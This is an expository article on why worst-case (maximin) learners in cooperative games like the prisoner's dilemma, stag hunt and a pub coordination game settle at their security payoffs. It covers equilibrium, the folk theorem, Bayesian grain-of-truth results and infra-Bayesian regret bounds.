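# Minimax learning in cooperation games: why robust learners settle on non-cooperative outcomes

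## Three games, and what a player can guarantee

In minimax learning, a learner chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This cautious rule comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. The rule is best justified in contests such as chess and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In many dealings between people, firms or computer programs, however, both sides can gain by cooperating. In these situations, a robust learner (a program that ranks its options by their worst case over a set of possibilities) can be sure only of the payoff it could force alone. Two robust learners often end up with just that payoff, though both could have had more.

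It is still partly unclear how much of this follows from the learner's caution and how much from other features of the learner or the game. Researchers have proved some of it, conjectured more, and run many simulations. Three small games, each with two players and two actions, are enough to explain the terms they share.

### The games

Most of the definitions below come from the textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009). It describes a game in normal form as a list of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. Payoffs include everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player. In each cell of the tables, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks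 the column.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate interrogation rooms, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown use two users of a network. Each can run correct software, which slows down when the network is congested, or defective software, which does not. If both run the correct version, their data packets wait 1 millisecond on average; if both run the defective one, they wait 3 milliseconds. If only one user runs the defective version, that user's packets don't wait and the other's wait 4 milliseconds. The exact figures matter little, because a game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever a lone defector does better than each of two cooperators, who do better than each of two defectors, who do better than a lone cooperator. The version here has the same payoffs as the one in Norman (2006), *Learning to Forgive*, a paper on how players might learn to cooperate.

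| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. In the passage that Skyrms (2001) quotes, everyone in a party hunting a deer knows that he must keep to his post, yet a man who saw a hare within reach would run after it. Skyrms's later book, *The Stag Hunt*, assumes that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what the others do, that nobody can catch a deer alone, and that a deer is worth much more than a hare. With two hunters and a smaller difference in value between deer and hare, the payoffs might be these.

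| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the third game, Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together but cannot contact each other beforehand. Alice prefers a pub called the Anchor and Bob prefers one called the Bell, but each would rather be together at the other's favorite pub than alone at their own.

| Pub game | Bob: Anchor | Bob: Bell |
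|---|---|---|
| Alice: Anchor | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Alice: Bell | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This game is a variant of the textbook battle of the sexes, in which a couple chooses between two films. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's version, both players get 0 whenever they choose different films. Here, a player who ends up alone in their favourite pub still gets 1.

### Equilibrium and efficiency

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to either action, because it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An action that is always the best response is called dominant. The other two games have no dominant action. In the stag hunt, each player does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, and in the pub game by going wherever the other goes.

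A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the dilemma. The stag hunt has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. Two hare hunters would both gain by switching together, but hunting hare is still an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to stag alone gets nothing. In the pub game, meeting at the Anchor and meeting at the Bell are both equilibria.

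Equilibrium judges an outcome from each player's own point of view. An outside observer can instead check whether it is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The observer doesn't need to know how much Alice's payoff weighs against Bob's. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare this to judging payments in several currencies without knowing the exchange rates. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four outcomes are efficient, including the two in which one player exploits the other. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome and also the only equilibrium, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown identify as the dilemma. In the stag hunt, only hunting the stag together is efficient, so the other equilibrium is inefficient. In the pub game, both meetings are efficient, but Alice and Bob disagree about which is better.

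A player may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each action. The payoff is then the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The reason to randomize is clearest in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. One player takes both coins if they match, and the other takes both if they don't. A predictable player loses, and in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability one half. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

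Randomizing also adds an equilibrium to the pub game. If Bob goes to the Bell with probability 3/4, Alice expects 1.5 at either pub, so any choice of hers is a best response. The same holds for Bob if Alice goes to the Anchor with probability 3/4. When both randomize this way, each expects 1.5, which is less than either would get if they met at either pub.

### The payoff a player can force

Suppose now that Alice knows nothing about how Bob will choose and is unwilling to guess. For each of her strategies she can still work out the lowest payoff that any behaviour of his could leave her with. The strategy whose lowest payoff is highest is her maximin strategy, and that payoff is her maximin payoff, or security level. Write u(s, t) for what she earns when she plays s and he plays t. Her maximin payoff is

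maxₛ minₜ u(s, t).

Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain the formula as a sequence of moves. Alice first commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one. Bob learns her strategy, but not the outcome of any randomization, and then picks the response that hurts her most. Few real opponents would behave like this, but her maximin strategy earns at least its guaranteed amount against any opponent, malicious or not, without assuming that the opponent is rational.

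In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates may get 0, while one who defects always gets at least 1. Mixing the two does not raise this guarantee, because a player who cooperates with probability p expects only 1 − p against a defector. The maximin payoff is therefore 1. In the stag hunt, hunting hare always yields 3, while a player who hunts stag with probability p may expect as little as 3 − 3p, so the maximin payoff is 3.

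In the pub game, if Alice must pick a single pub, the Anchor guarantees her 1 (the worst case is that Bob goes to the Bell) and the Bell guarantees her nothing. If she instead goes to the Anchor with probability p, her expected payoff is 3p when Bob is at the Anchor and 2 − p when he is at the Bell. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/2, where both are 1.5. Alice can therefore guarantee herself an expected payoff of 1.5 by tossing a fair coin, and by the same calculation Bob can guarantee himself 1.5 too.

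A coin helps Alice here, but not in the other two games, because which of Bob's choices hurts her depends on her own. In the dilemma, the only danger is that the other player defects, and in the stag hunt, it is that the partner goes after hare. Here the danger is that Bob goes wherever Alice doesn't, so she can hedge by randomizing between the Anchor and the Bell. The coin is also safer than her mixed equilibrium strategy, which is to go to the Anchor with probability 3/4. That strategy earns her 1.5 on average if Bob plays his own equilibrium strategy, but only 1.25 if he always goes to the Bell.

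The minimax payoff reverses the order of moves. Bob commits himself first, Alice replies as well as she can, and he chooses his strategy so that her best reply is worth as little as possible:

minₜ maxₛ u(s, t).

It measures how severely one player can punish another who anticipates the punishment and responds. In the dilemma, a defector holds the other player to 1, while a hare hunter cannot hold the other hunter below 3. In the pub game, if Bob always went to the Bell, Alice could join him there and get 2. He punishes her most by going to the Bell with probability 3/4 and the Anchor with probability 1/4, which leaves her with an expected payoff of 1.5 at either pub.

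So the minimax payoff equals the maximin payoff in all three games. In every game, the minimax payoff is at least the maximin payoff, because a player can use its maximin strategy whatever the others commit to. The reverse inequality requires the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. Under this theorem, each player's maximin payoff equals its minimax payoff in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions and mixed strategies. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's payoff is always the negative of the other's.

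Shoham and Leyton-Brown derive the theorem from the existence of an equilibrium. Suppose Alice earns v in some Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Her maximin payoff cannot be above v, because she would then gain by switching to her maximin strategy. It cannot be below v either, because Bob is playing a best response to her, which in a zero-sum game is the response that hurts her most. Her equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees her v. A similar argument shows that her minimax payoff is also v.

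None of the three games here is zero-sum, but the equality holds in every two-player game. *Assignment #3* (2023), a problem sheet from Leyton-Brown's course at the University of British Columbia, leaves the proof as an exercise. Alice's maximin and minimax payoffs depend only on her own payoffs in the game, so replacing Bob's payoffs with the negative of hers changes neither value. The resulting game is zero-sum, so the theorem applies.

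With three or more players, a player's maximin and minimax payoffs can differ, and another exercise on the UBC sheet gives an example. The first player chooses T or B, the second L or R, and the third U or D. The third player loses 2 if she plays U against T and R, or D against B and L. Otherwise she earns 0. By mixing U and D evenly she limits her expected loss to 1, and no other mixture does better, so her maximin payoff is −1. To hold her to −1, the other two would have to play T and R together half the time and B and L together the other half, which they could do if they watched the same coin. If they toss separate coins, they will sometimes play the harmless pairs. The most they can do is play each harmful pair a quarter of the time, so her minimax payoff is −0.5.

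### When both players play safe

The minimax outcome of a game is the result when every player uses a maximin strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this outcome is always a Nash equilibrium. It is also always efficient, because one player can gain only at the other's expense. Neither property is guaranteed in a game where players can all gain by cooperating.

| Game | Minimax outcome | Payoff to each | Nash equilibrium? | Better for both |
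|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | 1 | yes | both cooperate: 2 each |
| Stag hunt | both hunt hare | 3 | yes | both hunt stag: 4 each |
| Pub game | both toss a coin | 1.5 on average | no | meet at either pub: 3 and 2 |

The pub game fails the equilibrium test because when one player plays safe, the other does better by not playing safe. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Alice can expect 2 by going to the Anchor, but only 1.5 by tossing her own coin. If the players can't toss coins, each one's safest choice is their own favourite pub. They then sit apart and get 1 each, although either could have got 2 by joining the other.

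In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the maximin strategy, the dominant action and the equilibrium strategy, so seeing two learners defect reveals little about why they do it. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare may be guarding against the worst outcome or may expect the other player to hunt hare. Hare is also the better choice when the other player is equally likely to hunt either animal, which makes the equilibrium where both hunt hare risk-dominant. The pub game is the only one of the three in which caution produces behaviour that is not part of any equilibrium.

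### Playing more than once

A learner needs experience, so the rest of the subject deals with repeated games, in which the same players play the same game, called the stage game, round after round. After each round they see what everyone did, so a strategy can depend on the whole history. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

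The number of rounds is infinite, or at least unknown to the players. With a known last round, self-interested players have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. To compare endless streams of payoffs, theorists use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of each later round. If a player earns r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its average payoff is

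(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps the average on the scale of the stage game, so a player who earns 2 in every round has an average of 2. γ can represent either patience or the probability of another round, and the mathematics is the same. As γ approaches 1, the early rounds stop mattering and the average depends on long-run play.

Repeating a game widens the range of outcomes players can achieve. Alice and Bob can take turns between the pubs, which at γ = 0.9 gives about 2.53 to whoever gets the first evening in their favourite pub and 2.47 to the other. In the dilemma, a player can cooperate until the first defection and then defect for ever. Against such a player, steady cooperation averages 2, while defecting from the start averages 3(1 − γ) + γ, or 3 − 2γ. Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more, and two players using this strategy are then in equilibrium.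 By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can use conditional strategies like this one to sustain any feasible payoffs above their minimax payoffs.

They can also go on defecting forever, since the best response to a player who always defects is still to defect. Repetition therefore makes the better outcomes possible but not certain, and the outcome depends on how the players learn. A learner in the repeated dilemma has any number of rounds to discover that its partner would reciprocate cooperation, and an early mistake barely reduces a patient learner's overall payoff. Why, then, would a learner that guards against the worst case stay at a payoff of 1 in the dilemma, 3 in the stag hunt and 1.5 in the pub game?

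## What makes a learner robust

What makes a learner robust depends on which worst case it guards against. Researchers call at least four kinds of learner "robust", and they don't all behave the same way in the stag hunt.

The simplest robust learner plays its maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case payoff across every action the other player could take. In the stag hunt, it always hunts hare and gets 3. Minimax-Q, an algorithm that learns a game's payoffs by playing it, also uses a maximin strategy.

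A learner can also take the worst case over a set of hypotheses. Suppose a hunter is sure that her partner hunts stag at least 80% of the time but has no idea how much more often. In the worst case, hunting stag earns her 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average, which is more than the 3 she would get from hunting hare, so she hunts stag. If she also thought it possible that her partner never hunts stag, her worst case from hunting stag would be 0 and she would hunt hare.

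Other researchers judge a learner by its regret, the gap between what it earned and the most it could have earned in the same circumstances. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024), for instance, defines a robust policy as one that minimizes the largest possible regret. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare while the partner waits for a stag has a regret of 1, and a player who hunts stag alone has a regret of 3. A player who hunts stag a quarter of the time has an expected regret of 0.75 whatever the partner does, and no other mixture has a lower maximum. A player who minimizes maximum regret therefore sometimes hunts stag, which a maximin player never does.

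Risk aversion is also different, because it requires probabilities. Suppose the payoffs are kilos of meat and a hunter believes that her partner hunts stag with probability exactly 0.8. She expects 3.2 kilos from hunting stag but may still prefer a certain 3, because she dislikes the 20% chance of going home with nothing. The earlier hunter, who knew only that the probability was at least 0.8, had less information but still hunted stag because she cared only about the average payoff.

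Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with learners that plan for the worst case over a set of hypotheses. The case for using such a learner in a repeated game starts from the trouble Bayesian learners have in finding out how the other player behaves, even with plenty of time to do so.

### The grain of truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the other player might be using. After every round it raises the probability of the strategies that predicted the latest move well and lowers the rest. It then plays a best response to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that two such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if both of their priors gave positive probability to the play that actually follows. Norman (2022) explains this result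 in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*.

This condition is known as a grain of truth. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, defines it for a countable list of hypotheses as giving the true one a probability above zero. The size of that probability hardly matters because evidence accumulates. If Alice gives Bob's actual strategy a probability of one in a million, that probability rises relative to that of any strategy that predicts his moves less well, and in the long run her forecasts become nearly right. Bob learns about Alice in the same way. Each then plays a best response to a nearly correct forecast of the other's play, so together they are roughly in equilibrium.

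Under the theorem, the forecasts become accurate only about what actually happens, so Alice may never learn how Bob would have responded had she acted differently. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, so they may still settle on permanent defection in the repeated dilemma.

Without a grain of truth, more experience may not help. Gelb describes a learner who watches a series of coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with an unknown bias. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

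A learner that faces another learner can easily be in the same position. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. It has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent as a whole. And if it knew a prediction of its own behaviour, it could do the opposite. The same difficulties arise with an opponent of equal complexity, since to model each other perfectly, each learner would have to contain the other.

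A reader who commented on Gelb's essay doubted that a learner needs to simulate what it learns about. The reader's example was a machine that takes in a network and reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large networks in general, but a learner can find out which one the machine reports just by submitting a network in which every point is connected to every other. A reply in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It argued that no class of hypotheses that people could specify and a machine could learn would include an exact description of the real world.

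### Impossibility results, and a way around them

Even unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) starts with two players who each assume that the other chooses at random with fixed but unknown probabilities. Either player could learn to predict such an opponent. But their best responses change as their estimates change, so neither plays with fixed probabilities, and each in effect believes that they are more sophisticated than the other.

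Nachbar's theorem generalizes this example. It concerns the set of strategies that the players consider possible, and it sets three conditions:

- **Learnability:** whichever strategy in the set the opponent uses, a player's forecasts of the next move become accurate in almost all rounds.
- **Consistency:** each player has a strategy within the set that is at least nearly a best response to that player's beliefs.
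- **Diversity:** if the set contains a strategy for one player, it also contains simple variants of it for the other, such as one that follows the same pattern with the actions relabelled.

In a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three. In the pub game, for any strategy of Alice's that doesn't randomize, the diversity condition ensures that the strategies she considers possible for Bob include one that always goes to the pub she is not going to. Nachbar calls this strategy an evil twin. If Bob used it, Alice would learn to predict him and would come to expect at most 1 per evening. But a player who responds optimally to her beliefs always expects at least her minimax payoff, which is 1.5, so Alice's strategy can't be optimal. Nachbar extends the argument to strategies that randomize, so no strategy in the set is a best response, and consistency fails.

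The theorem covers the pub game however patient the players are, because a player can guarantee a higher payoff by randomizing than by sticking to one action. In the stag hunt, randomizing doesn't raise the payoff a player can guarantee, and the proof covers only impatient players. The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because an impatient player can defect whatever it believes.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a related result about games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs. As Norman summarizes it, some equilibria in which players randomize cannot be learned in such games.

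Norman thinks that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strict. Bob would spoil his own evenings too if he kept avoiding Alice, so a rational Bob would not do it and Alice doesn't need to be able to learn it. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play. Under this weaker condition, Bayesian learners can reach an approximate equilibrium in games where both players do best by matching, including the stag hunt and the pub game. One of his proofs requires the players to know a limit on how many past rounds either strategy depends on. It also assumes that they start with a uniform prior over the strategies within that limit. In matching pennies, the impossibility result still holds for players who are not too patient.

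Another response is to enlarge the prior until it includes the other learner. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program uses the oracle itself. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random. A Bayesian learner that uses the oracle is itself one of these programs, so a prior over all of them has a grain of truth when two such learners meet. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of outputs, some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. An algorithm can therefore produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, but there is no general way to tell when a guess is close enough. The grain of truth is thus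 possible in principle, but a learner that has to act after finitely many steps can only approximate it.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism instead makes the hypotheses less specific. In the interview, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest follow no pattern the learner could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities to all the bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include every probability distribution in which every second bit is zero, which leaves the other bits open. Averaging these distributions would defeat the purpose, because the result is a single distribution that again gives probabilities to all the bits.

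Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a hypothesis as a rule that assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over what the learner may observe next. The set must be closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. In each round the environment may follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows may depend on everything that has happened so far. The hypothesis is true if the environment always follows a distribution in the set, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

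A learner judges a policy, its plan for the whole game, by the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. If U(p, e) is the average payoff of policy p in environment e, the value of a hypothesis H is

V(H) = maxₚ minₑ U(p, e),

where e ranges over the environments that H allows. This has the same form as the maximin payoff, but the minimum now covers only part of what the other player could do. The learner still has a prior, which gives ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses. Within each hypothesis there are no probabilities, only a set of possibilities, and economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian.

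Gelb uses a bet to illustrate why this might help against other agents. A powerful predictor asks a gambler one of two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely. The gambler can decline, or can bet on an answer and win $1.10 if it is right and lose $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian gambler who sees no link between the choice of question and the answers will accept, since the bet seems to be worth 5 cents on average. But the predictor knows how the gambler would answer and picks a question the gambler will get wrong whenever there is one. The gambler therefore wins only when right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An infra-Bayesian gambler who allows for every way of choosing the question finds that each bet loses money in the worst case, and declines. This gambler would also decline if the question were chosen at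 random, and would miss out on the average gain of 5 cents.

### Tit-for-tat as a hypothesis

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Alice might have the hypothesis that Bob plays tit-for-tat. This hypothesis allows exactly one environment. In this version of the game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, whatever the other does, and raises the other player's payoff by 2. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating once lowers Alice's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round. If she is patient, her best policy is to always cooperate, and the hypothesis has a value of 2.

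A looser hypothesis is that Bob cooperates with a probability of at least 0.9 after any round in which Alice cooperated, and may do anything after a round in which she defected. Cooperating now brings her at least 1.8 in the next round, so cooperation is still the best policy, and the value is 1.8 for a patient Alice. Many strategies fit this hypothesis, including tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation, and programs far more complex than Alice's that happen to reward cooperation, and she doesn't need to know which one Bob is using.

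The least specific hypothesis is the vacuous hypothesis, ⊤, which allows Bob to do anything. It is true of every opponent, so no observation can refute it. Its value is the maximin payoff, which is 1 in the dilemma. Hypotheses can also be partly vacuous. One of Appel and Kosoy's proofs uses hypotheses that predict what follows one recommended action in each situation and allow anything to follow the others.

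If some hypothesis in the prior is true, a patient learner is guaranteed an average payoff at least about as high as that hypothesis's value. If several are true, the highest of their values sets the guarantee. Suppose Alice's prior includes all three hypotheses. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, all three are true and she can count on about 2. If he departs from exact tit-for-tat but reliably rewards cooperation nine times out of ten, she can count on 1.8. If neither description fits him, she can count on 1. She may earn more than the guaranteed amount.

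It holds only if the learner can find out which hypotheses are true without risking a permanent loss. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of two possible worlds. In one, a certain first move leads to permanent heaven and the alternative to permanent hell, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. No policy does well in both. The repeated dilemma contains traps of this kind. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob either always cooperates or will defect forever after her first defection. She can find out which only by defecting. Defecting earns her 3 per round against the first Bob, but against the second it leaves her with 1 per round, when she could have had 2 by continuing to cooperate.

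Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, since Alice can regain Bob's cooperation by cooperating once. Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's that covers hypotheses with finitely many states, if the learner can always get from any state to any other. Any collection of such hypotheses is learnable, meaning that a single learning method comes close to the value of each as the learner becomes more patient.

### A working example

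In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian learner, which they describe as the first. The program stores its beliefs as a finite list of evaluators. Each evaluator calculates an expected payoff from a probability distribution, scales it and adds a constant. The constant records the value of possibilities that observations have ruled out, which keeps later choices in line with the plan that looked best at the start. The program handles ordinary uncertainty by averaging evaluators, and Knightian uncertainty by keeping them separate and using the lowest result. In each round, it calculates this lowest result for every policy on a list and follows the policy with the highest one.

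The researchers tested the program mainly on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. With a single evaluator, the program behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner. In another test, the first arm's chance of paying out was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change both at every step. The program always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per step. On average, this choice earns at most 0.3 less per step than the other arm would, while always choosing the first arm could earn 0.5 less. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm. The program also would not switch even if the first arm did better for a long time.

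The most informative test involved a trap. One arm paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better arm also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian learners that did assign one and chose the arm with the highest expected payoff.

| Risky worlds | Learner | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
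|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian program did far better than a Bayesian learner with a badly wrong prior. Compared with a Bayesian learner with the right prior, it did no better in risky worlds and much worse in safe ones. Its advantage is that it didn't need the right prior, but caution was also the right policy in the test where this helped.

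These results are weak evidence about repeated games. The program handles only stateless problems, in which the situation is the same in every round. It could not represent even tit-for-tat, because against that strategy the situation depends on the learner's own last move. Its regret also kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the general guarantee requires the average shortfall to shrink towards zero.

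### How strong is the guarantee?

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees then provable for infra-Bayesian learners were "pretty weak". In one of his examples, a learner has a good action and a bad one, and its payoff also depends on what the environment does. The learner chooses the bad action as long as its observations strictly alternate between two values, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. This barely lowers its worst-case payoff under any of the simple hypotheses Matolcsi considers, in which each action has its own fixed set of possible distributions. Any such hypothesis that gives the environment enough control to keep up the pattern also allows it to do something more harmful, so the alternating pattern is never the worst case. But a real environment might well alternate for harmless reasons, and the learner would then keep choosing the bad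 action.

The learner in this example still earns at least the guaranteed amount, because the environment is more favorable than the worst case. But the guarantee doesn't require the learner to make use of the better conditions. In a repeated game, the learner could similarly fail to benefit from a partner who is more cooperative than any hypothesis in the learner's prior would predict.

Better hypotheses can prevent some of these mistakes. Matolcsi considers an environment that produces one observation at every step whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and a different one at the others. A learner whose hypotheses have finitely many states cannot describe this sequence in full, but it can have a hypothesis that correctly describes every fourth and every ninth step and leaves the rest open. That is enough to rule out persistent bad play on this sequence. Matolcsi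 counts this as an improvement on classical learning theory, in which a learner with finite-state hypotheses could still fail. He doesn't know how rich the hypotheses would have to be to rule out such failures in general.

Appel and Kosoy later strengthened a different part of the theory, which concerns how quickly a learner can achieve the value of a true hypothesis. Their method uses a prediction market in which one bettor represents each hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the market's forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would keep winning until it had more money than the market contains, which is impossible. The forecasts must therefore come to fit every true hypothesis. The learner chooses its actions by weighing their expected payoff against what they would reveal.

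For problems that consist of repeated episodes with finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew with the power 2/3. Under the new bound, making the average regret per episode ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many episodes, rather than 1,000. However, their general upper and lower bounds don't match, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the square-root rate is still open.

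The new bounds don't answer Matolcsi's objection, because Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the value of a true hypothesis. They avoid the more demanding comparison with the best action in hindsight because, in some of these environments, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. A learner can therefore meet their bounds and still fail to take advantage of an unusually favorable environment. The bounds guarantee it a high payoff only if its prior contains a true hypothesis with a high value. When the other player is a learner that fits none of the more specific hypotheses, the only true hypothesis is the vacuous one.

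## Why a worst-case guarantee stops at the maximin payoff

A robust learner that knows nothing about its opponent can count on its maximin payoff and no more. The argument runs as follows:

1. A robust learner can count on the value of the best true hypothesis in its prior, but not on more.
2. If the opponent could be anyone, the only hypothesis sure to be true is the vacuous hypothesis, ⊤.
3. The value of ⊤ is the maximin payoff.
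4. So against an arbitrary opponent, the learner can count only on its maximin payoff.

Each premise is fairly sound, but the conclusion is only about the payoff a learner can guarantee. Showing that two such learners will end up at the maximin payoff requires further assumptions.

### Testing the premises

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay that develops an idea of Kosoy's, states premise 1 as a proposition about a simple kind of learner with a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies which moves the other players might make in each state, without giving probabilities, so a single move it rules out refutes it. The learner always acts on the unrefuted hypothesis with the highest value. Since no move can refute a true hypothesis, the learner never acts on a hypothesis with a lower value than a true one. Until its current hypothesis is refuted, it earns at least about that hypothesis's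 value. It loses a limited amount with each refutation, and there can't be more refutations than hypotheses, so these losses hardly affect a patient learner's average payoff.

The "but not on more" in premise 1 follows from the definition of value. Whatever policy the learner uses, a hypothesis H allows some environment in which that policy earns no more than V(H). The learner may do better in other environments, but it can't count on being in one of them.

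The essay also assumes that the learner can always return to its starting state, which excludes traps such as a player who defects forever after the first defection.

Premise 2 holds because every hypothesis other than ⊤ rules out some behavior, and some possible opponent would behave that way. This argument depends on the opponent being arbitrary. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) argued in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that AI researchers should instead look for the best learner against a specified class of opponents. Many learners, for example, would respond to a fixed habit. If Alice knows that Bob will join her at the Anchor for good once she has gone there 100 evenings in a row, and she is patient, she can count on a payoff of nearly 3 instead of 1.5. She can't count on that payoff if Bob might go to the Bell no matter what she does.

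A learner can also be left with only ⊤ because its other hypotheses are too rigid. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat but makes the opposite move in 1% of rounds. If Alice's hypotheses don't include probabilities, his slips will eventually refute every one that would have made her cooperate. She then defects and averages 1.02, when steady cooperation would have earned her 1.98. His slips wouldn't refute the looser hypothesis that he cooperates at least 90% of the time after she does. But no single move can refute a hypothesis about probabilities, so the learner would need a statistical test, which *Infra-Bayesian haggling* leaves to later work.

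Premise 3 extends the maximin payoff from one round to the whole repeated game. Alice can guarantee at least this payoff by using her maximin strategy in every round. Remembering earlier rounds can't raise the guarantee, because ⊤ also allows a Bob who knows her entire plan. Before each round, he can work out the probability of each of her actions and make the move that hurts her most. If she can't randomize, he knows exactly what she will do. The policies in the essay can't randomize, so for them ⊤ is worth only 1 in the pub game, not 1.5.

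To get this guarantee, Alice needs to know her own payoffs but nothing about Bob's payoffs, intelligence or habits. She may even be able to learn her own payoffs as she plays. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a repeated zero-sum game in which the learner doesn't know the payoff table, while the opponent knows both the table and the learner's policy. It measures how far the learner falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the table.

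The guarantee is robust because it requires so little information, but it is also low for that reason. The argument never uses the fact that Bob would gain from cooperation too, so it would be exactly the same if his payoffs were the negative of Alice's.

### The folk theorem

To see why the folk theorem holds, suppose two players follow a pattern of play that gives each more than their minimax payoff. If either departs from it, the other holds them to their minimax payoff from then on. The player who departs gets a limited gain at first but a lower average payoff afterwards. If γ is close enough to 1, the loss outweighs the gain, so neither player wants to depart.

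In the dilemma, the threat of permanent defection sustains steady cooperation when γ is at least 1/2, but it can also sustain an unfair bargain. Suppose Alice cooperates in every round while Bob defects in every third. She averages about 1.33 per round and he averages about 2.33. Alice is most tempted to defect in the round before Bob's next defection, when she could take 3 instead of 2 and is due to get 0 in the next round. But if γ is at least about 0.83, she does better to keep cooperating than to trigger permanent defection.

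Norman draws the full range of equilibrium payoffs for this dilemma as a four-sided region. At one corner, both players get 2. At another, which is permanent defection, both get 1. At each of the remaining two, one player gets 1 and the other gets 2.5. Norman calls this range "an embarrassment of riches". He quotes a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, who found no accepted theoretical justification for assuming that players will reach an efficient equilibrium.

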